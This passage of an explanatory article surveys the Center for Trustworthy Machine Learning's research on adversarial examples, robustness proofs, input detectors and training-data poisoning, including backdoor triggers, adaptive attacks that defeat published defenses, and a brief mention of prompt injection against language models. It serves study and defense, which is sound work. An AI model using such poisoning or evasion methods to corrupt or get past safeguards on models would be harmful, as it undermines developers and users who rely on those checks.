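# The research program of the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

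## The program announced in 2018 and the six universities behind it

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) was a research project of six US universities that studied how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, and how to defend those systems. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that pays for basic research, began funding it in October 2018. Patrick McDaniel, a computer security researcher then at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), led it. The other five universities were Stanford University, the University of Virginia, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the Berkeley and San Diego campuses of the University of California.

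The center pursued three research directions in parallel. One dealt with attacks on models already in use, another with attacks on the data that models learn from, and the third with the theft of models and the abuse of models that generate fake content.

### Training, inference and threat models

One example in *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", is a malware classifier, a program that decides whether a piece of software is malicious. Its developers collect a large set of programs, label each one malicious or benign, and describe each by a list of numbers called features, rather than writing rules for spotting malware. The model is a formula h(x), where x is the list of features for one program. The formula also contains adjustable numbers called parameters.

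During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers as close as it can to the labels. The developers then check the model's accuracy on programs they held back from training. In the next stage, inference, the model classifies new programs. Its parameters stay fixed, and it usually outputs a probability for each of the two answers.

All of this assumes that the programs the classifier meets in use will resemble the ones in its training data. People who write malware have a strong incentive to break that assumption. They can alter a malicious file, often only slightly, until the classifier accepts it as harmless. Such a file is called an adversarial example. They can also plant misleading files where the developers gather their data, which is called poisoning. In a third attack, model extraction, they submit many files, record the verdicts and train a copy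 of the classifier on the results. They can then use the copy to find adversarial examples, because a file that fools it will often fool the original too.

How much this matters depends on the attacker, so security researchers begin with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A "white-box" attacker knows something about the classifier's internals, such as its parameters, while a "black-box" attacker can only send it files and see its outputs. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy under a given threat model. The threat model must limit what the attacker can do, because an attacker with unlimited control over the training data could make the classifier learn anything.

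Researchers can support a claim of robustness in two ways. They can measure empirical robustness by running the attacks they know about and reporting the accuracy that remains. A stronger attack may later lower that figure, especially an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. They can also prove mathematically that no attack within the threat model can succeed, or that none can do more than a stated amount of harm. This guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they fall within the threat model.

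### The 2016 survey

Two years before the award, McDaniel co-wrote a survey of this field with Nicolas Papernot, then his doctoral student at Penn State, and Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. US Army research offices supported the work, so it is background to the center rather than one of its results.

Papernot and colleagues complained that the field was fragmented. Researchers in machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation were all studying attacks, but few had tried to build a common vocabulary. In their survey, they addressed this with a single threat model for the whole path data takes, from a sensor or file, through processing and the model, to the action that follows.

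The survey sorted attacks first by stage. At training time, an attacker can change labels, insert or modify examples, or tamper with the learning algorithm. The survey cites an older result that a learner aiming for 90% accuracy can tolerate an attacker who controls less than about 10% of the data. At inference time, the survey divided attackers by their knowledge and their goal. Some want the model to give a wrong answer, while others want to learn about the training data or copy the model.

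One of the black-box attacks in this map matches the running example. Its designers made random changes to malicious PDF files, kept the variants that a classifier scored as less suspicious, and repeated the process until the files evaded the classifier. According to the UVA Security Research Group, one of the designers was David Evans of the University of Virginia, who later joined the center.

Defenses lagged behind attacks. Papernot and colleagues considered protection at inference time largely an open problem. They also warned that if a defense hides the information attackers use but does not correct the model's mistakes, an attacker can defeat it by training a substitute model and developing attacks on that.

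The survey's last technical section describes a limit on how resilient models can be to attack. Let L be the lowest average error that any model of a given family can reach on ordinary data. Suppose that an attacker is present with probability q, and can change the data so much that even the best model in the family, chosen with the attack in mind, has an average error of L + α. Then every model in the family has an expected error of at least L + qα, because its error is at least L when no attacker is present and at least L + α when one is. For example, if a family of malware classifiers can do no better than 2% error on ordinary files, and an attacker who is present a tenth of the time can push the best achievable error to 32%, the expected error is at least 5%.

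A second theorem gives a partial remedy, which is to use a richer family of models that can draw more complicated boundaries between malicious and benign files. If the richer family's best model beats the simpler family's best by at least β on every kind of data, some model in the richer family has an expected error below L + qα − β. But richer models need more data. With a dataset of fixed size, they may fit chance patterns in it and do worse on new files, which brings accuracy and resilience into conflict. Papernot and colleagues did not think the two were opposed in principle, since nobody could fool a classifier that was right about every possible input.

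The survey calls the first theorem "no free lunch", but both theorems are more modest than that name suggests. The first assumes an attack that no model in the family can withstand, and the survey leaves open when such attacks exist. The benefit in the second disappears if the attacker finds an attack that works equally well against the richer family. Neither theorem shows how much an actual classifier must give up to become resilient. To find that out, researchers would need ways to measure robustness, which were among the first things the center promised.

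### Three research directions

According to the award abstract, which Penn State's *SaTC* project page reproduces, the center was to develop a "scientific understanding of the risks inherent to machine learning" and the tools, metrics and methods to manage them. The abstract sets no numerical targets or milestones, so it provides a basis for judging the kinds of results the program produced but not their quantity.

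The first direction was security at inference time. The abstract uses "inference attacks" to mean attacks at this stage, though in privacy research the phrase usually means deducing private facts from a model or dataset. The center promised "formally grounded" measurements of robustness against adversarial examples, and to describe the limits of attacks and the resources they require. For the malware classifier, that would mean finding out how much of a file an attacker must change, or how many queries the attacker must send, to get the file past the classifier.

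The center's second direction was to develop rigorous measures of robustness to corrupted training data, along with training methods that withstand manipulation. A developer of the malware classifier could then say how many planted files it tolerates and train it to tolerate more.

The third direction, "abuses of ML", was the most loosely defined. It covered the general security implications of sophisticated machine learning, including the misuse of generative models to make fake content. The only planned product the abstract described for this direction was a set of mechanisms to stop someone from stealing a model by interacting with it. The abstract listed fake content as a subject for study but did not specify what the study would produce.

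This plan resembles the 2016 survey. Its first two directions match the survey's two stages. The survey treated model extraction as an attack at inference time, but the plan places it in the third direction. A good part of the survey covers the privacy of training data and the fairness of models, but the abstract mentions neither.

A slide from the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, prepared for a meeting of NSF-funded investigators in June 2022, names five problems behind the program:

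- Researchers' understanding of the threats was fragmented.
- Attacks could cripple domains where security is critical.
- Adaptive attackers got around defenses.
- "Synthetic reality", meaning convincing fake content, threatened society.
- Strong provable guarantees were lacking.

(The slide bears the header of a 2015 meeting, evidently left over from a template. CPS-VO's *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), an entry in an online archive of research projects, places it at the 2022 meeting.)

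The first problem repeats a criticism made in the survey six years earlier. The third and fifth are closely connected. If researchers test a defense only against existing attacks, the next adaptive attack may defeat it, whereas a proof rules this out for the attackers it covers. The slide accordingly lists algorithms and systems with "provable robustness guarantees" among the center's aims. This is a stronger commitment than the one in the abstract, which covered well-founded measurements of robustness but not proofs that systems were safe.

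The center argued on its *Outreach & Education* page that researchers had a unique chance to deal with robustness before machine learning was "widely deployed and exploited in critical systems". When Penn State announced the award in 2018, McDaniel said he wanted a "new science of safe machine learning" as a basis for using the technology in new domains, so that nobody could exploit it to hurt its users.

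The same announcement listed financial systems, self-driving cars and network monitoring as critical systems that were starting to use machine learning. In UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018), the university's investigator Kamalika Chaudhuri justified the research by pointing to how common the technology had become in shopping, web search and smart speakers. The argument for acting early therefore makes sense for critical systems, where adoption was still under way, but it came too late for consumer products.

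### Investigators and the division of work

Penn State's 2018 announcement lists seven investigators: McDaniel at Penn State; Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford; Chaudhuri at San Diego; Evans at Virginia; Somesh Jha at Wisconsin; and Dawn Song at Berkeley. The poster *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022) lists Jacob Steinhardt instead of Song for Berkeley and gives no reason for the change. A second copy of the San Diego release, on UC San Diego's news site, gives the number of universities as seven but lists only these six.

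No known public document divides the three directions among the six universities. Each partner university had its own NSF award, but CPS-VO's *SaTC* entries for Virginia and Berkeley carry the same abstract as Penn State's and assign no direction to either campus.

The table below is therefore a reconstruction from the investigators' publications and talks. Besides the works already named, it draws on the list of papers at a workshop, ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019); the abstract of a talk by Jha, DS3 Summit's *Trustworthy Machine Learning (TML)*; and the schedule of a June workshop at Stanford (2026), where Boneh chaired a session on prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in text that a language model will read.

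| Campus | Investigators | Expertise (reconstructed) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | McDaniel | Computer and network security; classification of attacks on machine learning | Papernot and colleagues |
| Stanford | Boneh, Liang | Security of language-model systems (Boneh); poisoning (Liang) | Stanford; ICML |
| UC Berkeley | Song (2018), Steinhardt (2022) | Attacks on learning agents, removal of ownership marks from models (Song); poisoning (Steinhardt) | ICML |
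| UC San Diego | Chaudhuri | Learning from private data, from biased samples and in the presence of an attacker | UC San Diego |
| Virginia | Evans | Evading malware classifiers; detecting adversarial examples; privacy | UVA Security Research Group |
| Wisconsin | Jha | Robust learning; machine learning in cars and aircraft | ICML; DS3 Summit |

The expertise overlaps across campuses and research directions. Poisoning is listed under both Stanford and Berkeley, and Evans alone has published on attacks on classifiers, defenses, and privacy.

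### Funding and the move to Wisconsin

NSF granted the center $9.98 million over five years through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, its program for cybersecurity research. It was a "Frontier" award, a type meant for center-scale projects. According to the San Diego release, the program had more than 225 new projects that year, totaling $78.2 million, so the center's grant equaled about an eighth of the total.

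Penn State's record lists $4,971,520 for its share, with dates from 1 October 2018 to 31 October 2023. Grantome, a website that copies federal grant records, lists only $2,954,421 under fiscal year 2018, perhaps because NSF paid the award in installments. The Virginia and Berkeley awards ran from October 2018 to September 2023.

McDaniel moved to Wisconsin in the fall of 2022. CDIS, the university's computing school, still described him as the center's director and reported that several of his research assistants had moved with him. Wisconsin received a new award, number 2343611, under the same title and abstract. HigherGov's *Satc* page, another copy of federal records, lists the award at $3,366,846 with a start date of 1 October 2022 and an end date that was moved from 30 September 2024 to 30 September 2026.

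Adding the Penn State and Wisconsin figures together may count the same dollars twice, because when a lead investigator changes universities, NSF can move the unspent part of a grant to the new university. The program was planned for five years but stretched to eight, so papers from as late as 2026 can count among its results if they acknowledge the Wisconsin award.

### Courses, summer schools and a conference

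According to the abstract, the center planned to offer a massive open online course, an annual conference and a summer school for underrepresented groups, in addition to its research. It also planned webinars for high school students, advertised through She++, an organization that introduces girls to computer science.

The single public online course on trustworthy machine learning that the abstract described does not appear on the center's outreach page or its 2022 poster. The outreach page lists smaller activities instead: a webinar on YouTube, regular courses at Virginia and Berkeley, and a mini-course of three two-hour lectures that Evans gave at a summer school in Bertinoro, Italy, in 2019.

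In October 2018 the San Diego release reported that the center's scientists were already involved in a summer school for underrepresented groups. The outreach page describes a plan for another, aimed at graduate students and researchers, with short units on topics such as training-time attacks, but gives no dates. Most of the outreach that McDaniel and colleagues listed in 2022 was for younger people. All the universities ran summer camps, and the center took part in Girls Who Code and AI4ALL, two programs for school students. In 2019 it also gave a week of training to middle and high school teachers. Thirteen undergraduates, six of them women, had done research at Penn State and Virginia.

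In May 2022, Papernot invited papers for a new conference, SaTML, that would help build a "unified, coherent scientific community" (*2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2022). He and McDaniel chaired the program committee. The first edition took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023, more than four years after the center began. TrustAI Deep Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023) credits Papernot as a co-creator of the conference. SaTML belongs to the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, but the center's poster lists it among the center's contributions to education.

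The conference held its fourth edition in Munich in March 2026. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) lists the program chairs as Konrad Rieck of BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University. Neither had been among the center's named investigators. The outreach page had promised a research community that would outlive the project, and the best evidence that one exists is that others now run the conference. The conference also covers a wider range of topics than the center's three directions, including the privacy and fairness questions that the 2016 survey had raised and the award abstract left out.

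## Defending trained models against adversarial inputs

### The smallest change that fools a model

The center's first research direction dealt with adversarial examples, which it had to define precisely to measure robustness as it had promised. For a classifier f and an input x, an adversarial example is the result of making the smallest change to x that changes f's answer, given some way to measure the size of a change. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) calls the size of that change the robustness radius of f at x. In practice, researchers usually set a limit on the size of the change and count any altered input within the limit that changes f's answer as an adversarial example.

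The radius is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose a classifier tells handwritten sevens from ones in images of 784 pixels (28 by 28), with brightness from 0 to 1. Each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the classifier answers "seven" when the total score is above zero. One image of a seven scores 0.5. An attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, each by δ. Each change lowers the score by 0.01δ, so all 784 lower it by 7.84δ. The answer flips once δ reaches 0.5/7.84, or about 0.064, which is about 16 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

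The attack works because hundreds of tiny effects all move the score in the same direction. If the attacker changed each pixel by the same amount but in random directions, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.02.

This calculation measures a change by the largest difference it makes to any one pixel, written ℓ∞. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give a general formula. Under the measure ℓp, the distance to a linear classifier's boundary is the score divided by the ℓq size of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of the weights' absolute values, 7.84. For straight-line distance, ℓ2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.28, which gives a radius of 1.79. Under ℓ0, which counts the pixels changed, an attacker would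 have to switch at least 51 pixels from one extreme of brightness to the other. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without the measure used and the limit on the size of the change.

### Why proofs and tests support different claims

For the linear classifier, the formula proves that no change of less than 0.063 per pixel can fool it on that image. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, have no such simple formula, so researchers usually test them by running attacks. An attack that succeeds with a change of 0.05 shows that the radius is at most 0.05, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit, which requires a proof.

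Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure a classifier's "astuteness", the share of inputs on which it is both correct and has a robustness radius of at least r. They could prove bounds on astuteness for some methods given enough data, but in their experiments they had to rely on standard attacks.

Two of the center's investigators, Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, worked with Aditi Raghunathan on proofs for neural networks. Their paper, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, counts as related work because it appeared at a conference in spring 2018, some months before the center's funding began. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) considered this and similar methods and judged that the best robust classifiers were far from satisfactory in both their guarantees and their efficiency.

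### Whether robustness is possible at all

Much of the center's theoretical work concerned why models are so fragile. One possible reason is that some learning methods are fragile by nature. In the nearest-neighbor study, researchers from San Diego and Wisconsin examined this possibility for a very simple method, which finds the k training examples closest to an input and takes a majority vote of their labels. They credit NSF and Army grants other than the center's, so this study too is related work.

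Wang and colleagues proved that if k stays fixed while the training data grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever similar inputs sometimes belong to different classes. With enough data, there will be a point very close to any such input where all k neighbors happen to have one label, and another where they all have the other label, so an attacker can change the prediction by moving the input slightly. Accuracy can still be high. If the best possible classifier errs on 5% of inputs, a method that copies the label of the single nearest neighbor errs on about 9.5%.

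Using a larger number of neighbors, k, fixes the problem in theory. If k grows in proportion to √(dn log n), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features, the method becomes as robust as the best possible classifier. But for 10,000 examples with ten features, the formula gives about 960 neighbors before multiplying by an unknown constant, and the authors considered values this high impractical. They instead proposed deleting training examples until no two with opposite labels lay within a distance r of each other, and then using a single neighbor. In tests, this beat the alternatives on two small datasets. On images of handwritten digits, which have many more features for the amount of data, it did slightly worse against small changes.

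A more pessimistic explanation is that adversarial examples result from how the data is distributed. In some high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds even 1% of the data lies a short distance from almost all the rest, a property mathematicians call concentration of measure. If images were distributed this way, a classifier that got 1% of them wrong would make a mistake close to nearly every image, however it was trained.

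Mahloujifar and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested whether real images behave like this. They considered a classifier whose mistakes fill some region of the space of images. They enlarged that region by the size of the change an attacker may make and counted the images inside it, since the attacker can push those images into error. For a given ordinary error rate, the smallest count over all possible regions gives the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack. Nobody can search all regions, so they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the resulting estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

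They applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by up to 8/255. For comparison, they used a robust model by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which misclassified 12.70% of ordinary photographs and 52.96% under attack. From the geometry of the data, they estimated that a model with about the same ordinary error rate could have an error under attack as low as 29.21%. On handwritten digits, the model's error under attack was 10.70% and the estimate was 8.28%, which suggested that the model was already near its limit.

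Two years later, Prescott and colleagues showed that even these estimates were too pessimistic. They replaced the boxes with half-spaces, regions on one side of a flat boundary, for which the formula in the previous example gives exact distances. Half-spaces are provably the best choice for some data that follow a bell curve in every direction. On artificial data of this kind, the new method estimated 84.18%, close to the correct answer of 84.13%, while the old method gave no useful estimate. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for regions that cover about 5% of ordinary photographs.

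| Largest change to each color value | Error under attack, boxes (2019) | Error under attack, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 13.66% | 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

So at 8/255, geometry allows a classifier to be right on more than 93% of photographs under attack. The apparent limit on handwritten digits also disappeared when the estimate for a region covering about 1% of digits dropped from 7.24% to 1.75%. Both Virginia papers acknowledge the center's award. They make a strong case that concentration does not explain the fragility of existing image classifiers, but they do not show how to build a better classifier. The classifier in the calculation gives the true label everywhere outside its error region, and nobody knows whether a learning algorithm could find it.

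### How much data robustness requires

Even if robust classifiers exist, developers might not have enough training data to find them. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) studied this problem for linear classifiers in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the classes overlap or lie close together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that some linear classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can move every input by a distance r.

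Suppose first that r is the largest distance for which this is true. An accurate classifier is then easy to learn, because a standard method has an expected error of at most order 1/n after n examples. A robust classifier is harder to learn, because for every learning method there is some dataset on which the expected error under attack is at least of order d/n. With d = 784 features, robustness could therefore take hundreds of times more data, ignoring constants. This is because many boundaries separate the two classes, but only one stays a distance r from both. Finding it requires examples near the edges of the classes, and the number required grows with the number of features.

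The paper describes an algorithm that takes each training example, finds the worst change within distance r and, if this fools the current classifier, adjusts the weights using the altered example. If the classes lie further apart than robustness strictly requires, the algorithm's expected error under attack is of order 1/n. The constant depends on the extra distance between the classes and no longer on the number of features.

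The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning lists this study on its 2022 poster but gives all the rates as 1/n, omitting the difference proved in the paper. The result is encouraging for data with well-separated classes, but it covers only cases where a perfect linear classifier exists, and the authors could not extend the lower bound to more flexible models.

### Attacks that break the rules of their domain

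So far we have assumed that the attacker can change every feature independently, which is reasonable for pixels but often impossible for other kinds of data. In records of network traffic, for instance, certain flags occur only in connections that use the protocol TCP. A record that combines these flags with a different protocol, UDP, describes traffic that could not exist, and a system that checks for such combinations could discard it.

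In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) measured how often attacks make this mistake. The team, based mainly at Penn State, learned the rules from data with a method devised by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The method starts with every possible rule of a given form and removes any that a real example breaks. This left 5,330 rules for a set of network records and 1,995 for a set of phishing and legitimate websites. The researchers chose the loosest kind of rule to give the attacker the most freedom.

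They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the features in the direction that most increases the model's error. Up to 82% of the resulting examples broke the rules (the center's poster says 80%). A program then tried to repair these examples by changing at most a fifth of their features. On the phishing data, it failed for about 40% of them. Many of the repaired examples in the study no longer fooled the model. In the best case for the defender, enforcing the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

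That figure counts every example the program could not repair as a success for the defender, so it assumes a system that checks the rules. Checking would also produce false alarms, since the rules learned from training data rejected 1.7% of ordinary network records in a separate test set. An attacker can also adapt to the rules. The same researchers designed an attack that changes one feature at a time, and after ten steps no more than 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The program could repair almost all of them. Such rules make attacks harder but don't guarantee safety. Learning them also becomes much slower as features are added, and the study used only ten or eleven.

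### Detecting altered inputs

Another defense screens the model's inputs and leaves the model unchanged. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector that uses the list of numbers each layer of a neural network computes from the input. At every layer, the detector finds the clean examples with the most similar numbers and counts how many belong to each class. If the network classifies an image as a cat, most of those examples should be cats. The detector calculates how unusual the counts are and combines the results across layers. It flags the image if the combined results are unusual for a cat but normal for another class, such as dogs.

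The Wisconsin researchers, whose paper credits the center, set up the detector without using examples of attacks. They compared it with five others on three sets of images, using three well-known attacks and an adaptive attack of their own, designed to make the neighbors look right as well. Their detector did better than the others in almost all cases, though one of the others scored higher against the adaptive attack on photographs of house numbers, at least on the main measure. The detector also recognizes images of unfamiliar kinds, but less well than a method that was trained on examples of them.

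Defenses like these have a long record of failing when other researchers attack them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry re-examined thirteen defenses published at leading conferences and got around all of them. The designers had tried to test their defenses against adaptive attacks, but the attacks were not strong enough. Raghuram and colleagues cite this work as a reason to distrust earlier detectors. Their own attack improves on testing with standard attacks alone, but they designed both the attack and the detector, and they assumed that the attacker knew only part of how the detector worked. Their results are therefore evidence of empirical robustness only.

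### A wider set of attacks

One remedy is to test against many more attacks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) breaks eight known attacks into interchangeable parts. An attack combines one of four ways to score the attacker's progress, one of three options for picking out the most influential features (one of which is to skip this step), one of three measures of size and one of four search methods. Two further steps are optional: a random starting point and a mathematical trick for keeping values within range. Together these choices give 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

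The study comes from McDaniel's group after its move to Wisconsin, and is best treated as related work. To rank the attacks, the researchers recorded the lowest model accuracy that any attack produced at each level of effort, then measured how far each attack fell short of this combined best. They used seven datasets and three threat models, which included computing time as well as the size of the change to the input. No attack was best in every setting, and the ranking depended heavily on the kind of data, the threat model and whether developers had trained the model to resist attacks.

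The usual practice of testing every defense with the same few attacks is therefore unreliable, because an attack that does well against one model may be a poor test of another. But even the 576 attacks only recombine known parts, so a model that survives them all has passed a hard test but has not been proven robust.

### Whether small changes are a realistic threat

A more basic objection to much of this work is that real attackers may not care about making small changes. Researchers adopted measures such as ℓ∞ because they wanted to change images without people noticing. A malware author only needs the altered file to run and do its damage. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether these measures mean anything outside images, or even for images, and that some doubt they are useful at all. They used the measures anyway because most attacks do.

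The domain-constraints study shows that a limit on the size of changes can allow some that attackers could never make. Mahloujifar and colleagues concede that it can also exclude changes that attackers would make. The best argument for studying small changes is that they pose an unusually clear problem, since the limit is a number and the correct answer for the altered image is normally the same as before. If researchers cannot make models robust under these conditions, they have little reason to expect success when the attacker has more freedom.

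Progress on this problem has been slow. Madry's model was right on about 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs under attack at the 8/255 limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% at the same limit, with a larger model tested against stronger attacks. They estimated that people would reach only about 90%, because some of the altered photographs no longer match their labels. Proofs of robustness cover far fewer photographs, about 40% at this limit in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) by Bohang Zhang and colleagues.

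Much of the field has moved on to language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that this shift has made the problems harder. The definition at the start of this section requires a way to measure changes to an input and a clear idea of a wrong answer, and both are often missing for language models. Someone who wants a chatbot to give dangerous advice can write any text, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. Without an agreed limit on what the attacker can do, it is hard even to state what a proof would have to show. Rando and his co-authors warn that another decade of research could pass without meaningful progress.

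## Protecting models from corrupted training data

### Three kinds of poisoning

The center's second research direction dealt with poisoning, the corruption of training data. In the usual version of the problem, a developer collects n clean examples and an attacker adds εn poisoned ones, where ε is a small fraction such as 0.03. The developer doesn't know which examples are poisoned and trains on the combined set, perhaps after filtering out examples that look suspicious. Ideally, the developer would have a proven upper bound on the model's error.

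*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) distinguishes attacks by their goal. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy across inputs, for example by making a spam filter useless. A targeted attack causes errors on a specific input or group of inputs, such as all emails from a particular sender. Targeted attacks need less control over the training data, and about 50 added examples can change the model's answer on a single input.

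A backdoor is a targeted attack that works only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase in a text or a sticker in a photograph. The model behaves normally on everything else, so ordinary testing usually misses it. An attacker who controls the training process can hide a backdoor even better by making it take effect only when a developer compresses the model, as the University of Virginia group reported in 2021.

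### From the median to Sever

Suppose 95 of 100 values lie near 0 and an attacker sets the other five to 1,000. The mean moves to about 50, while the median, the middle value in sorted order, barely moves. The attacker can push the mean as far as they like by choosing larger numbers, but they would need to control about half the values to do the same to the median. Ordinary training is vulnerable in the same way as the mean because it chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on each example, and a few extreme examples can dominate an average.

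Robust statistics, the study of estimates that resist corrupted values, solved this problem long ago for data with one feature, but data with many features is harder to protect. If data has 10,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, nearly every clean example lies about 100 from the center, because the small deviations add up to a distance of about √10,000. An attacker can place 5% of the data at that distance, all in one direction. A filter that checks only distance can't distinguish these examples from clean ones, yet they move the mean by 5. Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't solve the problem, because small errors in thousands of features also add up.

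Clean data has a variance of about 1 in every direction, but the poisoned examples raise it to about 476 in the attacker's direction. An algorithm can therefore look for the direction in which the data varies most and remove the examples that lie furthest along it.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to model training. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, but it credits other funders, so this is related work. The algorithm first trains a model as usual. For each training example, it then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that example would change if each parameter changed. Poisoned examples can shift the model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. The algorithm finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples with the most extreme values along it, and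 trains again, repeating this several times.

Sever has a proven guarantee that does not depend on the number of features. If the gradients of the clean examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and there is enough data, Sever will probably stop at a point where the true loss is almost flat, with a slope of order σ√ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Such a point is close to the best possible model for convex losses, which have no poor local minima where training can get stuck, but it may not be for neural networks. The square root also weakens the guarantee, since removing three quarters of the corrupted data only halves the bound.

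The researchers tested Sever on emails from the energy company Enron. A spam filter trained on clean data had an error of 3%. With 1% poisoned data, Sever's error was at most 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler defenses. With 3% poisoned data, a few attacks raised Sever's error to as much as 13.5%, because some poisoned examples looked harmless until the algorithm had removed others. A third round of removal brought the error down to 7.4% or less, but the researchers added it only after seeing the failures. They also simplified the algorithm to remove a fixed share of examples in each round, so the proof does not strictly cover these results.

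### Upper bounds on the damage

As with adversarial examples, researchers work from both ends: proofs give upper bounds on the damage, and successful attacks give lower bounds.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), which predates the center, derives upper bounds on the loss of a model trained on poisoned data. It considers a developer who filters out unusual examples and then minimizes a convex loss. Suppose an attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. Let L be the average loss of some fixed model on the clean data, and m its largest loss on any example that could pass the filter. This model's total loss on the clean and poisoned data together is at most n(L + εm). Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss is no higher. Since losses are never negative, its average loss on the clean data alone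 is also at most L + εm.

For example, if L is 0.03, m is 0.2 and the attacker adds 30% poison, the bound is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The researchers used a loss of at least 1 for every misclassified input, so the error is at most 9%. Applying this bound to new inputs requires assuming that they resemble the training data and that the filter does not discard important clean examples. The calculation also requires the clean data, which a developer under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and his co-authors meant it as a way to assess defenses at the design stage.

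The researchers first considered an ideal filter that uses the true center of each class. With 30% poison, they could guarantee an error of no more than 7% on handwritten ones and sevens (the MNIST 1–7 dataset) and 10% on photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish). A real filter has to estimate the centers from data that the attacker has already poisoned. Against such a filter, the same amount of poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. With 5% poison or less, the researchers could still certify that both datasets were resilient.

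### Lower bounds from attacks

For text, the upper bounds were much higher than the damage from any attack the researchers had found, which left the true worst case unclear. Koh and colleagues narrowed the gap by designing stronger attacks. They tested five common filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class. The filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, but not their new ones. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised the error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error in classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%.

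The new attacks worked because the poisoned examples were coordinated. A filter that removes isolated points, for instance, will accept an odd example if several others lie close to it. But the attackers also had a lot of information, including the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When the developer used a different loss function from the one the attackers expected, a filter that removes examples with high loss prevented much of the damage. The paper does not acknowledge a center award, although two of its three authors are listed as center investigators.

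The center funded a study at Virginia, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, in which Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) split an attack into two steps. The attacker first chooses a target model that would serve their purpose, then finds poisoned examples that make training produce it. The researchers proved that, for suitable convex losses, the trained model approaches the target as the attacker adds examples. After T examples, the largest difference in loss between the two models on any input is at most of order (log T)/T.

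They also calculated the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to reach a given target model. Suppose the target's total loss on the clean data is 600 higher than another model's. If each poisoned example can offset at most 2 of this difference, the attacker needs at least 300 (ignoring a term that penalizes large parameters). This minimum protects the developer only against that target, because another model might be just as harmful and require fewer poisoned examples.

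In one experiment, a model used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers picked a group of lower earners whom the model always classified correctly. When they added 1,866 poisoned records to the 15,682 clean ones, an increase of about 12%, accuracy on this group fell from 100% to 0.5%. They calculated that any attack producing the same model would need at least about 1,667 poisoned records, so theirs was nearly as efficient as possible. On the Dogfish dataset, they used 32 poisoned examples to lower accuracy from 98.5% to 89.8%, but the calculated minimum was 15, which left more room for improvement. They did not test the attack against any defenses.

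### Why some data resists poisoning

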